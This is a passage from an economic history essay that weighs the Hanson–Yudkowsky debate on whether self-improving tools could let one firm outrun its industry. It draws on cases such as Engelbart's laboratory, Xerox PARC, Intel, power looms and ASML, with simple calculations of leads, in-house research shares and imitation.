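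Xerox made a great deal of money from the laser printer, which it could sell and service much as it did its copiers. It had more trouble with products that needed a different business model. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom (2002) found that Xerox judged its spin-offs by its own business model, but the successful ones ended up with very different models. The ones that failed had done little to look for an alternative. In *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough argues that a young firm with an uncertain technology has to experiment, and that its parent's controls may get in the way.

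So Xerox paid for the research and other firms earned much of the return. This explains why Xerox did not dominate the computer industry, but not why neither laboratory used its tools to race ahead technically while it still had them to itself.

### Hanson's explanation

In the blog post *Friendly Teams* (2008), Hanson argues that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tool. Engelbart had the key insights years before most people. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

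The record supports much of this. The mouse needed another decade and a half of small changes before it was cheap and reliable enough for a mass market. PARC's researchers reworked much of how people used NLS, and Apple's engineers then reworked PARC's designs. On the ARPANET, programmers at many sites wrote and improved their own mail programs, and Engelbart's team couldn't persuade them to adopt the one in NLS.

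But a large community doesn't reliably produce good details. Yudkowsky mentions the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, a small feature. Over more than a year, 43 people at Microsoft had a say in it, and the result was mediocre. Hanson's explanation also doesn't show how much the tools helped. A team of 30 that became ten times as productive would have had many of those small insights itself.

### Yudkowsky's explanation

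Yudkowsky thought the tools helped very little where it mattered. At first he suggested that a computer might give people a 10% advantage on various kinds of problems, including some involving computers. Hanson asked whether he really believed that an office worker with modern computer tools was only 10% more productive than one with 1950 tools, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Hanson gave no figure himself, but he clearly thought 10% was much too low.

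Yudkowsky replied that he had been trying to be generous to Engelbart's idea of the computer as an aid to intelligence. Computers obviously help far more with some tasks, such as difficult integrals. But he said that a loop of tools improving tools depends on gains that people can reinvest in better tools, and gains in most office work don't qualify. He doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, and noted that some programmers still swore by Emacs, a text editor that works without one.

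The next day he gave a reason why the reinvestable part might be small. Engelbart was rightly delighted that moving text around on a screen would be much easier than retyping it. But most of the labour of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments, which happens unseen in the writer's head. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the work by a factor of ten, an expected gain of 20% would become 2%.

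If a fraction *f* of the work is mechanical, and a perfect tool cuts the time for that part to zero, the whole job takes 1 − *f* of the original time, so productivity is multiplied by 1 / (1 − *f*). That is a gain of 20% when *f* is one-sixth, but only about 1.7% when *f* is one-sixtieth. In the second case, no word processor can do better, because the writer still has to think for the other fifty-nine sixtieths of the time.

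The factor of ten is only a supposition, and Yudkowsky admitted that he was inferring a great deal from a single paper. Engelbart had also chosen programmers, for whom *f* was probably much larger than it is for writers. In the 1960s a programmer commonly handed in a deck of cards, waited hours for the output, and then found a misplaced comma. If half the work was like this, a tool that eliminated it would have doubled programmers' productivity.

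Hanson and Yudkowsky may both have been right, because a weak loop can produce a large total gain. As a rough illustration from chip design, better design software brought a roughly fivefold gain between 1990 and 2011, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about ten times in that period, so the gain was only about 17% per doubling. Someone comparing 1990 with 2011 would find Hanson's objection overwhelming, but estimating *k* requires the gain per round, which was small.

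### How productive was Engelbart's team?

Measuring the laboratory's own output well would help settle the argument, but nobody seems to have done so. Engelbart decided in 1962 that measurement could wait. He wrote that nobody would need sophisticated measurements to notice if the team was making headway, and that if there were no obvious gains after about a year, it would be time for more science. In the same report, a fictional user estimates that three people with such a system are perhaps ten times as effective as three without it.

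Engelbart and English wrote in 1968 that working on screen greatly reduced the effort of changing NLS, but they did not say by how much. They measured only small things, such as how fast people could point at a word. A later report by Engelbart, English and Evans has tables of how the load on the computer varied with the number of users and how long individuals paused between inputs. The tables show how busy people were, but not whether they were inventing things faster.

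Better evidence comes from experiments published in 1968 by Harold Sackman and colleagues at the System Development Corporation, a Californian software firm. Programmers debugged the same programs with or without direct access to a computer. Those with access finished substantially faster, but the gap between the best and worst programmers was far larger than the gap due to access. Both sides of the 2008 exchange could cite this result. The machine helped a lot, as Hanson would expect, but most of the variation came from differences between programmers, whose thinking the machine didn't change. The studies were small, though, and covered debugging, where direct access probably helps most.

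Another possible problem appears in the minutes of the 1972 discussion groups, where staff complained that the laboratory would rush out a makeshift system to meet an urgent need and then leave it as it was. Engelbart's plan had called for quick scaffolding, but the team was then supposed to use it to build something better. If the team often skipped that second step, the loop was weaker in practice than in the plan, however good the tools were.

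### Money and hardware

Lack of funding is the simplest explanation for the end of Engelbart's laboratory. It had almost no income apart from research contracts, so it could not continue when its sponsors lost patience. A firm whose tools made it much better at building tools might have avoided this by selling a little of what it made, as UberTool planned to do with its minor patents. SRI owned the patent on the mouse, but reportedly licensed it to Apple for only about $40,000. Lack of money can't fully explain why the pioneers didn't pull ahead, though, because PARC had plenty and didn't pull ahead of its competitors either.

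The price of hardware held back both laboratories. According to Sitaker, the 1962 report put fast memory at between 60 cents and $1.50 per character, so the 100,000 characters in a typical computer cost $60,000 to $150,000. A government laboratory could share such a machine among a dozen researchers, but no ordinary office could afford one. The first Macintosh had slightly more memory and cost $2,495 in total. Sitaker estimates that Engelbart's ideas took 20 years to begin reaching offices and 40 to spread through society. Offices probably spent much of those first 20 years waiting for cheaper chips.

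Neither laboratory could do much to shorten that wait. Engelbart's team bought its computers, and PARC designed the Alto around chips that anyone could buy. A better text editor in Menlo Park did almost nothing to help the factories that made memory, so the most important improvement in interactive computing came from outside the laboratories' own cycle of building better tools, and it reached Apple and IBM at about the same time as Xerox. PARC's only way to influence the chips was through Lynn Conway's simpler design rules, which she taught openly.

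## How strong must a self-improvement loop be for one firm to outrun its industry?

We can use simple arithmetic to estimate how much it mattered that Engelbart's laboratory and PARC relied on other firms' chips. The calculation needs three quantities: how much additional improvement a better tool brings, what share of the progress a firm relies on comes from its own staff, and how long its rivals take to catch up.

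### Outnumbered a thousand to one

Yudkowsky gives an example in one of the posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky. A firm builds tools that make its researchers 50% more productive. They use the extra productivity to build tools that add another 10%, and then tools that add another 1%. The gains multiply:

1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

If the firm has 30 researchers, they now do the work of 50. But if the outside world has 30,000 researchers, the firm's share of the world's research output has only risen from 0.1% to 0.17%.

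More rounds would add little, because the loop gain (the further improvement that each unit of improvement brings) starts at 0.2 and falls to 0.1. Even if it stayed at 0.2 forever, the total would only reach about 1.69. To match the outside world, the firm would need 18 consecutive boosts of 50% while the outside world made no progress.

Reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepted that better software may make it easier to write more software, but he saw no reason why this should let one firm outrun its industry. If the feedback is nearly as strong outside a project as inside it, the project gains little on everyone else. With a loop gain of 0.9, for example, every initial improvement eventually grows tenfold, but if that is true for all firms, none moves ahead.

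Yudkowsky thought the numbers would matter much less if a tool could do the researchers' work rather than just help with it. A firm with such a tool could add researchers without hiring anyone. None of the four historical technologies made this possible, because people still had to come up with most of the ideas.

### The in-house share

Suppose a firm produces a share *s* of the progress it uses and gets the rest from suppliers, universities and competitors. If its own research becomes more productive by a fraction *b*, its total progress goes from 1 to

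(1 − *s*) + *s*(1 + *b*) = 1 + *sb*.

With an *s* of 1% and a *b* of 50%, the firm progresses 0.5% faster. Yudkowsky thought a gain this small would go unnoticed, since companies and universities routinely put obstacles in their scientists' way that waste more than 10% of their potential. If the firm kept this advantage for twenty years and nothing leaked, it would be about five weeks ahead.

| Share of progress made in-house | Extra progress from a 50% boost | Research productivity needed to double total progress |
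|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 251 times |
| 1% | 0.5% | 101 times |
| 10% | 5% | 11 times |
| 50% | 25% | 3 times |
| 100% | 50% | 2 times |

The top row is a real case, Intel in 1971, the year of its first microprocessor. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Intel did 0.4% of the semiconductor industry's research that year. The estimate is based on spending, which probably understates Intel's contribution. But even if its true share was ten times as large, doubling its researchers' productivity would have sped up the progress it relied on by only 4%.

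The loop is also weaker for a firm that does only a small share of the research. If a better tool would bring *k* units of further improvement to a firm that did all the research, it brings only about *sk* to a firm that does a share *s*. If *s* is 1%, *k* would have to reach 100 before the firm could sustain a runaway on its own.

### Going it alone

A firm could raise *s* by relying less on others. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argues that people who write about the future often underestimate how much would be lost by this. Until a few centuries ago, small tribes made most of what they needed. Modern goods contain parts from distant places, made of materials from still other places, and the gains from specialisation far outweigh the cost of transport. Specialists who work near one another also get better at improving what they make. When regions had little contact, the smaller ones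 grew more slowly.

If a firm that makes 1% of the progress it uses cuts itself off, its in-house share, *s*, rises to 100%, but its progress falls to 1% of its old pace. A 50% boost raises that to only 1.5%. The firm's researchers would have to become a hundred times as productive to get back to the old pace.

Hanson says that one small group could outgrow the world only if its technology met two conditions. Progress in it would have to depend only on advances in the same area, which the group could keep making by itself, and that progress alone would have to be enough to take over. He knew of no technology like this. Even molecular nanotechnology could directly make only factories' physical capital very cheap, and he put spending on that at about 5% of GDP. Making the rest of manufacturing cheap would also take complete automation, including quality control and error recovery.

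Yudkowsky objected that computers don't work the way Hanson's argument suggests. Although sending data cost almost nothing, a typical computer in 2008 did its hard calculations on its own processors instead of sending them to distant specialised ones. This example is weaker now, because phones and laptops routinely send AI tasks to data centres full of specialised chips.

A better objection is that a firm can keep its own work secret while still reading other people's papers and buying their products. It then keeps all of its 1 + *sb*, although it gives up the revenue from selling its tools. The strategy works best when few firms use it, because each firm relies on outside progress, which shrinks if they all keep their work secret.

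In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks why, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, did pull away from chimpanzees. Practically no genes passed between the two lineages, so neither could copy improvements in the other's brain, and each had an in-house share of 100%.

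### What a lead in time is worth

If a technology improves by a factor of *m* each year and rivals trail the leader by *L* years, the leader's version is *m*^*L* times as good as theirs.

- At 4% a year with a two-year lag, the factor is 1.04² ≈ 1.08.
- At threefold a year with a three-month lag, it is 3^0.25 ≈ 1.32.
- At a hundredfold a year with a three-month lag, it is 100^0.25 ≈ 3.2.

A three-month lead can therefore be worth much more than a two-year lead. The formula assumes that one number can measure quality, that progress is steady, and that rivals follow the same path at the same speed. Real rivals sometimes skip a step or copy a machine without learning to use it well.

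When an industry improves at a steady rate, a firm that stays the same amount of time ahead keeps the same proportional lead. A chipmaker two years ahead at the pace of Moore's law can fit twice as many transistors on a chip as its rivals, and if it is still two years ahead a decade later, it can still fit twice as many. To pull away, the leader has to lengthen the lag, and how fast it can do that depends on its in-house share. Take the firm that is 1.32 times ahead, and suppose generously that this makes its researchers 32% more productive. If it makes a tenth of the progress it uses, it moves 3.2% faster than its rivals and gains about 12 days on them in a year. If it makes all of its own progress, it gains nearly four months in the first year, which more than doubles the lag, and it gains ground faster after that.

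Faster progress may also shorten the lag. Suppose the same firm is three months ahead when new public research raises everyone's pace from threefold to a hundredfold a year. The firm's technology is still 1.32 times as good as its rivals', but they can now close that gap in about three weeks. Its lead grows to 3.2 times only if rivals stay three months behind. If lags always shrink in proportion to the speed of progress, the firm's lead, *m*^*L*, never changes.

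Some delays don't shrink this way, because better research does little to speed up pouring concrete for a factory or winning a court case. A short lag can also matter if improvement is fast enough. In one of Yudkowsky's 2008 scenarios, a country has working copies of human minds that run on computers at ten thousand times human speed. It gets an improvement fifty minutes before its rivals, which gives its researchers the equivalent of nearly a year to find the next one. Yudkowsky also imagines a trick that delivers superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time, so the first to find it wins even if the race was close. He doesn't think such a trick is plausible, but the example shows that large enough returns could make up for a very short lead.

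### When each step takes more work

Improvements also tend to get harder to find, or to matter less. One reason, Hanson writes in IEEE Spectrum, is that repeated equal improvements to one part of a machine help the whole machine less each time.

Bloom and colleagues tried to measure how research productivity has changed, starting from the equation

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

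If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep improving a technology by the same percentage every year. Moore's law is a convenient test because the number of transistors on a chip grew at a nearly constant rate between 1971 and 2014. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides it by the average income of male college graduates to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold while the growth rate hardly changed, so research productivity fell by 6.8% a year.

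The 18-fold figure depends on which research is counted. The increase falls to 8-fold if each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, and rises to 26-fold under a broader count. The paper also found declines in other fields, including crop breeding and medicine. But there are exceptions, such as cotton and wheat, whose yields grew steadily for long periods with roughly constant research, according to What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*.

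Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the last. Effort rose even though researchers in 2014 had far better computers and design software. The loop from better chips to better chip research ran throughout, but the problems got harder faster than the tools improved. If the loop gain had been 1 or more, a fixed number of researchers should have been able to keep Moore's law going.

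One objection is that it is strange to expect steady exponential growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings make a chip about 32 million times as dense. Going from 32 million to 64 million is a far larger step than going from one to two, so it unsurprisingly takes many more people. What's New Under the Sun replies that researchers' equipment also improves, which in standard growth models is enough for a constant number of researchers to sustain the percentage growth. The objection may justify avoiding the word "harder", but it doesn't help UberTool, whose plan requires the gains to compound.

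Research also has aims that transistor counts don't capture, such as using less power. A shift toward those aims could explain some of the decline, but to explain all of it, the share of research aimed at density must have fallen from 100% to about 5%. What's New Under the Sun reasonably doubts that it fell that far.

The newest challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen, while firms' average growth after accounting for patents had fallen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. But a patent can cover a breakthrough or a trivial change, so patent counts are a weak measure of ideas. Trouble with selling also can't explain the chip result, because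 Bloom and colleagues measured transistors, not revenue. If Fort and colleagues are right about the wider economy, though, a firm with excellent tools for invention could still struggle to turn its inventions into growth.

Diminishing returns also help rivals catch up. Each new step costs the leader more than the last, while a follower can often study the leader's product and avoid approaches that failed.

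### The four technologies

Brown and Sharpe's share of American machine tool output, under 3% in 1900, gives a rough idea of *s*. The firm's share of progress was probably higher because of its inventions, but even at 10%, a 50% boost to its own research would have sped up its total progress by only 5%. There is no good figure for *m* because nobody has measured the yearly improvement of machine tools as a whole.

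Compilers had the lowest *m* of the technologies with a measured rate. At Proebsting's 4% a year, a compiler maker would have to stay about 18 years ahead for its customers' programs to run twice as fast as everyone else's. CompCert's 12% disadvantage against GCC equals about three years of progress at that rate. Compilers had a loop gain of at most 0.2, so their makers were also unlikely to lengthen such leads by using their own product.

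Chips improved much faster, and their loop was probably stronger. If each doubling of transistors took 14% more effort despite the 17% gain from better design software, it would have taken about 34% more without that gain. On a logarithmic scale, the software supplied slightly over half of the productivity gain a fixed staff would have needed to keep up, which gives a *k* of about 0.5. This is probably an overestimate, because design is only part of chip research and much of the improvement in software came from programmers' ideas.

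Intel's in-house share also grew. By 2014 its research effort was 347 times its 1971 level, while the industry's had grown 8-fold on the same measure. If Intel's share started at 0.4%, it ended at roughly a sixth. That is a huge share for one company, but multiplying it by a *k* of 0.5 gives Intel's own loop a gain of less than 0.1.

Suppose that using the Alto had made Xerox PARC's researchers 20% better at developing interactive computers every year, and that Apple had followed the same path eleven years behind, the gap between the Alto and the Macintosh. By 1984, Xerox would have been more than seven times as good as Apple at developing them. At 4% a year, it would have been about 1.5 times as good. Xerox's products in 1984 show no sign of a sevenfold advantage, so the yearly gain was probably well below 20%, or rivals had already obtained much of it by hiring people from PARC.

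## How did the gains reach rivals and customers?

Rivals shared in Xerox's progress partly by hiring people from PARC. In other cases, the firm that made a tool spread the gains itself by selling the tool to anyone who would pay.

### Keep it or sell it

Suppose the firms in an industry spend $1 billion a year on production. One of them, with 2% of the market, invents a tool that cuts production costs by 10%. If it keeps the tool to itself and its output stays the same, it saves 10% of $20 million, or $2 million a year.

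If the inventor instead licenses the tool to every other firm for a quarter of what each saves, those firms save $98 million and pay $24.5 million of it in fees. Their costs are then 7.5% lower, and competition brings prices down to match. The inventor's own costs fall by the full 10%, so it also gains 2.5% of $20 million, or $0.5 million. In total, it gains $25 million, more than twelve times what it would earn by keeping the tool to itself.

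Let *S* be what the tool would save the whole industry, *m* the inventor's market share and *p* the share of users' savings that the inventor can charge. If the inventor keeps the tool to itself, it earns *mS*. If it sells the tool, it earns *p*(1 − *m*)*S* in fees plus *pmS* on its own output, for a total of *pS*. Selling therefore earns more whenever *p* is larger than *m*. For selling to be the better choice, a firm with 2% of the market has to charge only a little over 2% of the savings, while a firm with 60% would have to charge more than 60%.

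A firm that keeps its tool to itself could also use its lower costs to expand. The inventor would need a quarter of the market to earn $25 million a year at the old prices, and it would have to reach that share before rivals found an equivalent tool.

Selling has a further advantage if many industries can use the tool. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argue, for example, that better semiconductors make research more productive in the industries that use them. A firm that keeps such a tool to itself gives up the benefit of what other firms would invent with it. But Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also expect too little innovation, too late, if toolmakers and users deal with each other only as buyers and sellers.

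The Boston Manufacturing Company, which wove cotton on power looms of its own design, at first sold equipment and licences to other firms, but in 1823 it stopped selling them except to closely related companies. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, compare its options in the early 1820s. A licence earned a one-time fee of $15, and building a loom for another mill earned a one-time profit of $35. A loom in the company's own mill earned more than $200 every year. Its machine shop could build only a limited number of looms, so each one it sold left one fewer for its own mill.

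My formula would have given the company the wrong answer, because it assumes that the inventor can't expand. Boston Manufacturing could add looms for years without driving down the price of cloth, since most of its competition came from handlooms and heavily taxed British imports. But keeping its looms didn't stop other mills from weaving by power. William Gilmour, an immigrant mechanic, had a different loom running by 1817. It later proved better, and he sold the drawings to another mechanic for $10.

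### Complementary assets

To expand and make money from a good tool, a firm also needs things such as factories, sales staff and repair services. The economist David Teece called these complementary assets in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986). He wanted to explain why inventors so often earn less from their inventions than imitators or suppliers do.

In Teece's account, who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can copy it and how scarce the complementary assets are. The inventor has time to build those assets or negotiate for them if copying is hard. When copying is easy, the profits tend to go to whoever already owns the scarce assets. If the assets aren't scarce either, competition passes most of the gain on to customers.

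One of his examples is the CT scanner, which the British music and electronics company EMI brought to American hospitals in 1973. Hospitals needed training and fast repairs for the complicated machine, and General Electric already provided these for its X-ray equipment. EMI lost its lead within about six years and left the business soon afterwards. The theory also fits Xerox, which invented the laser printer and succeeded with it.

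An inventor without such assets may have to accept a very low price. Bessen and Nuvolari describe a device, patented by Ira Draper, that kept the edges of cloth straight on a power loom. It saved a mill about $35 a year in wages on each loom, but in 1830 Draper's successor was selling it for $2. If it lasted five years, the price was about 1% of the savings. By the formula above, a mill with 2% of the country's looms would have gained more by inventing the device and keeping it to itself. Draper was an independent inventor, and mill owners could buy other versions.

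UberTool expects its low costs to let it enter most industries, but it would need different complementary assets in each one, and the firms that own them would be its competitors.

### How soon rivals catch up

Most of the systematic evidence on imitation comes from surveys of American manufacturers in the 1980s and 1990s. Mansfield's 1986 review, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, summarises a study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, a rival needed about 65% as much money and 70% as much time as the innovator to bring out a legal imitation. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

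Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that did not appear in its patents. The study relied on the innovators' own estimates for 14 products that nobody had yet copied.

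In a separate survey of 100 American firms, published in 1985, Mansfield found that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They knew the details of a new product or process within about a year.

We can combine the two surveys to estimate how short a lead might be. Suppose a product takes three years to develop, and a rival hears about the project after 15 months and starts at once. The rival needs 70% of three years, or about 25 months, so it finishes about four months after the innovator. If it waits until the product is on sale, it finishes about 25 months behind. This is a rough estimate because the surveys covered different firms. Many rivals presumably wait to see whether a product succeeds.

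*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured the delay before other firms cited a piece of work, which was typically 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These figures are longer than Mansfield's but consistent with them, since a firm may understand a rival's process years before it produces anything that builds on and cites it.

### Secrecy and lead time

UberTool would use its tools only inside the firm, so it would be protecting processes, which are easier to hide than products. The main evidence on how firms do this is the 1983 Yale survey. In it, 650 research managers in 130 industries rated each method of protection from 1 to 7 (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987, *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*).

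| Method of protection | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Patents ranked last among the ways to protect processes, mainly because competitors could legally invent around them. Disclosure was a particular problem for makers of metal-cutting machine tools, whose managers thought patents revealed too much about both products and processes.

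The managers also estimated how long it would take to duplicate a rival's innovation well enough to affect the market. For a major unpatented process, the typical answer was one to three years in 84 of 129 industries. In another 23, it was longer or the managers thought timely copying was impossible. For an ordinary unpatented process, the typical answer was a year or less in 74 industries. A firm that kept its tools secret could therefore expect a useful lead, but in most industries it would need a new major improvement every few years to maintain it.

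The Carnegie Mellon survey of 1994 found that firms relied even more on secrecy. Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, asked 1,478 research laboratories what share of their innovations each method had protected effectively. Secrecy and lead time each protected just over half of new products, and secrecy was the leading method for processes. Secrecy ranked first or second for products in 24 of the 33 industries they could compare with the Yale survey, up from none in 1983. The surveys used different scales, and Cohen and colleagues did not know what had caused the change. They found that lead time tended to go together with strong sales, service and manufacturing, as Teece would expect.

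In more recent surveys, more firms still rated secrecy as important than patents. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) uses US government surveys from 2008 to 2015. Among all firms with at least five employees, 14% considered trade secrets at least somewhat important and 5% said the same of ordinary patents. In a sample with many more research-performing firms, the figures were 52% and 35%. The surveys didn't ask about lead time or complementary assets, so we can't use them to check whether the older ranking of those methods still holds.

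Chipmakers also learn from one another's experience. In a 1994 study of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992, the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that each doubling of a firm's cumulative output cut its costs by about 20% on average. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from a foreign rival's chip as from a domestic rival's.

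A firm learns three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, but its rivals together usually make far more chips. If a firm makes 10% of the world's output, its own chips contribute 10 units of learning and everyone else's contribute 90 ÷ 3, or 30, so three-quarters of what it learns comes from outside. It would need to make a quarter of the world's output to learn as much from its own production as from everyone else's. The study covers one product and infers learning from prices and output, so the same ratio may not hold for design software or machine tools.

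### The innovator's share of the value

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business outside farming have kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. They initially capture about 7%, and that share shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up.

A simple calculation shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. Suppose an innovation yields a benefit of 1 a year for ever, and we discount future benefits at a yearly rate *r*. The total is worth 1/*r*. The innovator's profits start at 0.07 and shrink by 20% a year, so they are worth about 0.07/(*r* + 0.20). Dividing the second by the first gives

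innovator's share = 0.07*r* / (*r* + 0.20),

which is 2.2% when *r* is about 9%. Most of the value comes in later years, when the innovator's profits have largely disappeared.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, again found that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gains. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that the share was as low as 2%, though he expected it to be well below 100%.

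Studies of particular innovations suggest that innovators keep a larger share. Mansfield and his colleagues examined 17 industrial innovations and found a median yearly return of 56% for society and 25% for the innovator. If both returns continued at a steady rate, the innovator's share would be a little under half. But firms had developed these innovations for profit, whereas Nordhaus's estimate covers productivity growth in general, including ideas that nobody could charge for. Under both estimates, other people usually get more than half of the gains.

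### Why rivals share on purpose

Some inventors have given their improvements to competitors. Bessen and Nuvolari explain how this can be profitable while a new technology is still competing with an old one.

Suppose a product costs $10 to make by the old method and $6 by the new one. Few firms can use the new method yet, so the old method still supplies most of the market and the price stays at $10. One firm using the new method then cuts its cost to $5. It earns $5 a unit whether or not it shows another such firm how, because neither makes enough to change the price. If the other firm later shares an improvement in return, both gain.

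The reasoning changes once the new method has replaced the old one and any number of firms can use it. Competition brings the price down to $6. A firm that cuts its cost to $5 earns $1 a unit if it keeps its improvement secret, and nothing if everyone has it.

American power weaving roughly followed this pattern. From 1817 to 1833, while power looms were replacing handlooms and imports, mechanics visited one another's shops and left many of their best inventions unpatented. The labour needed to weave a yard of coarse cloth fell from 15.9 minutes at Boston Manufacturing in 1819 to 8.3 minutes at another mill in 1835. Once the old methods had gone, loom patents rose sharply and mechanics largely stopped sharing their inventions freely.

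Makers of Bessemer steel, a cheap steel for railway rails, shared knowledge even more systematically. From 1866 the holders of the American patents gave licensees plans for a plant, trained their staff, and required them to open their own plants to the group. Between 1867 and 1877, the price of steel rails, minus the cost of the iron in them, fell from $122 to $27 a ton. In 1877, when American Bessemer steel first made up more than half of all rails sold, the producers formed a new patent pool and closed it to newcomers.

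In both industries, a shortage of skilled people kept new firms from entering quickly. Gilmour could not get his loom to work until a weaver with experience of English looms showed him how. A rival who had the drawings would therefore still have needed skilled people to get a mill working. The shortage helps explain the sharing, but the model leaves out other motives, such as the reputation an engineer gains by publishing.

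Firms that use a tool may also share it to split the cost of developing it, as the competitors who jointly maintain LLVM do. *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* argues that digital design and online project management have made this easier. Other firms, such as IBM with FORTRAN, want to make something cheap because their customers need it alongside the firm's main product. *Laws of Tech* calls this commoditising a complement.

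### Comparing the four technologies

Hanson lists fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor is ahead of the rest, some of which he added at Yudkowsky's suggestion. Besides the factors already mentioned, leads grow when competitors start with unequal resources, or when someone can seize a valuable resource for much less than it is worth. Buyers who insist on the best product, or on the one everybody else uses, can also widen a lead. Leads shrink when antitrust law restrains the winner, when firms own shares in one another, or when each can survive in its own niche. Having more competitors reduces the best one's lead over the second best but increases its lead over the average.

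Yudkowsky also thought that competitors share more when they have similar values and expect the rewards to come gradually. He wrote that Engelbart was more likely to share the mouse with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values were to cooperate.

The table groups the main channels in the four cases. Its ratings are judgements about how much each channel helped the technology spread. Sale is a form of what Hanson calls interdependence, while staff moves and publication leak information. Public funding is not on his list, but it mattered in at least two of the cases.

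| Technology | Sale of the tool | Staff moves | Publication | Law and licences | Public funding | Cheap copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | Strong: makers sold to rivals, though Maudslay apparently did not | Strong: Maudslay's pupils | Some: manuals, but much skill stayed unprinted | Slight obstacle: British export bans | Some: numerical control | Some: mechanics built their own first tools |
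| Compilers | Some: Turbo Pascal | Little evidence | Strong: Pascal kits and GCC | Strong: the AT&T decree and GCC's licence | Some: university research | Strong, once source code is available |
| Chip-design software | Strong: three main vendors | Some: Synopsys's founders | Strong: SPICE and simpler design rules | Mixed: open code, but also export controls | Strong: MOSIS | Weak: users need licences and factory files |
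| Interactive computing | Weak at first: the Star was late and costly | Strong: Xerox spin-offs | Strong: Engelbart's demonstration | Slight obstacle: the mouse patent | Strong: ARPA | Weak until hardware became cheap |

Each of the four technologies had at least two strong channels, though no channel was strong for all four. Having several channels makes an advance harder to keep secret. Suppose each of five channels independently has a 40% chance of bringing an advance to some rival within two years. The probability that the advance stays secret for those two years is then 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If the firm completely closes two of the channels, the probability rises only to 0.6³, or about 22%.

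UberTool could refuse to sell, publish or take public money, but it would still have employees, and a court or government could force it to license what it had. But the calculation probably exaggerates its difficulties, because a firm that is good at closing one channel is likely to be good at closing others.

### Do tools that reproduce themselves spread by their nature?

Maudslay's pupils could make their own tools, and a programmer can compile a compiler with a copy of itself. Tools of this kind don't necessarily spread, even if anyone who has one can make more and set up in competition.

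The four cases give this idea only limited support. Interactive computing spread widely although a mouse and a text editor can't build a computer. Chip-design software can't make chips either, and it spread mainly because vendors sold it. Compilers are the best case for the idea, but even they are easy to copy mostly because they are software, and a word processor is just as easy to copy. Self-compilation also lets a rival with the source code produce the finished tool without further help from its maker.

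Using tools to make more tools also lowers only one of the costs of entering a market, the cost of equipment. A lathe could help make another lathe, but a new workshop still needed skilled people and customers.

The owner of such a tool can also use it to make copies, which could give the owner more reason to keep it to itself. Boston Manufacturing had to divide a limited number of looms between its own mills and its customers. If its looms could have built more looms and trained people to run them, it could have filled its own mills much faster. It would also have had less reason to share, since in Bessen and Nuvolari's model sharing is harmless only while something stops new producers from taking over the market.

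## Where have gains from better tools stayed concentrated?

Selling a tool to everyone spreads its benefits, but a competing seller doesn't always emerge. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits on silicon wafers, has had no competitor at the leading edge since 2011. TSMC, Intel and IBM have each held positions nearly as strong. If a self-improvement loop produced any of these leads, UberTool's plan would look better than the four historical technologies suggest.

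### How ASML came to be alone

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) cites ASML's estimate that nine EUV steps can replace 34 DUV steps on a 7-nanometre chip. But air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with almost perfect mirrors. It makes the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second.

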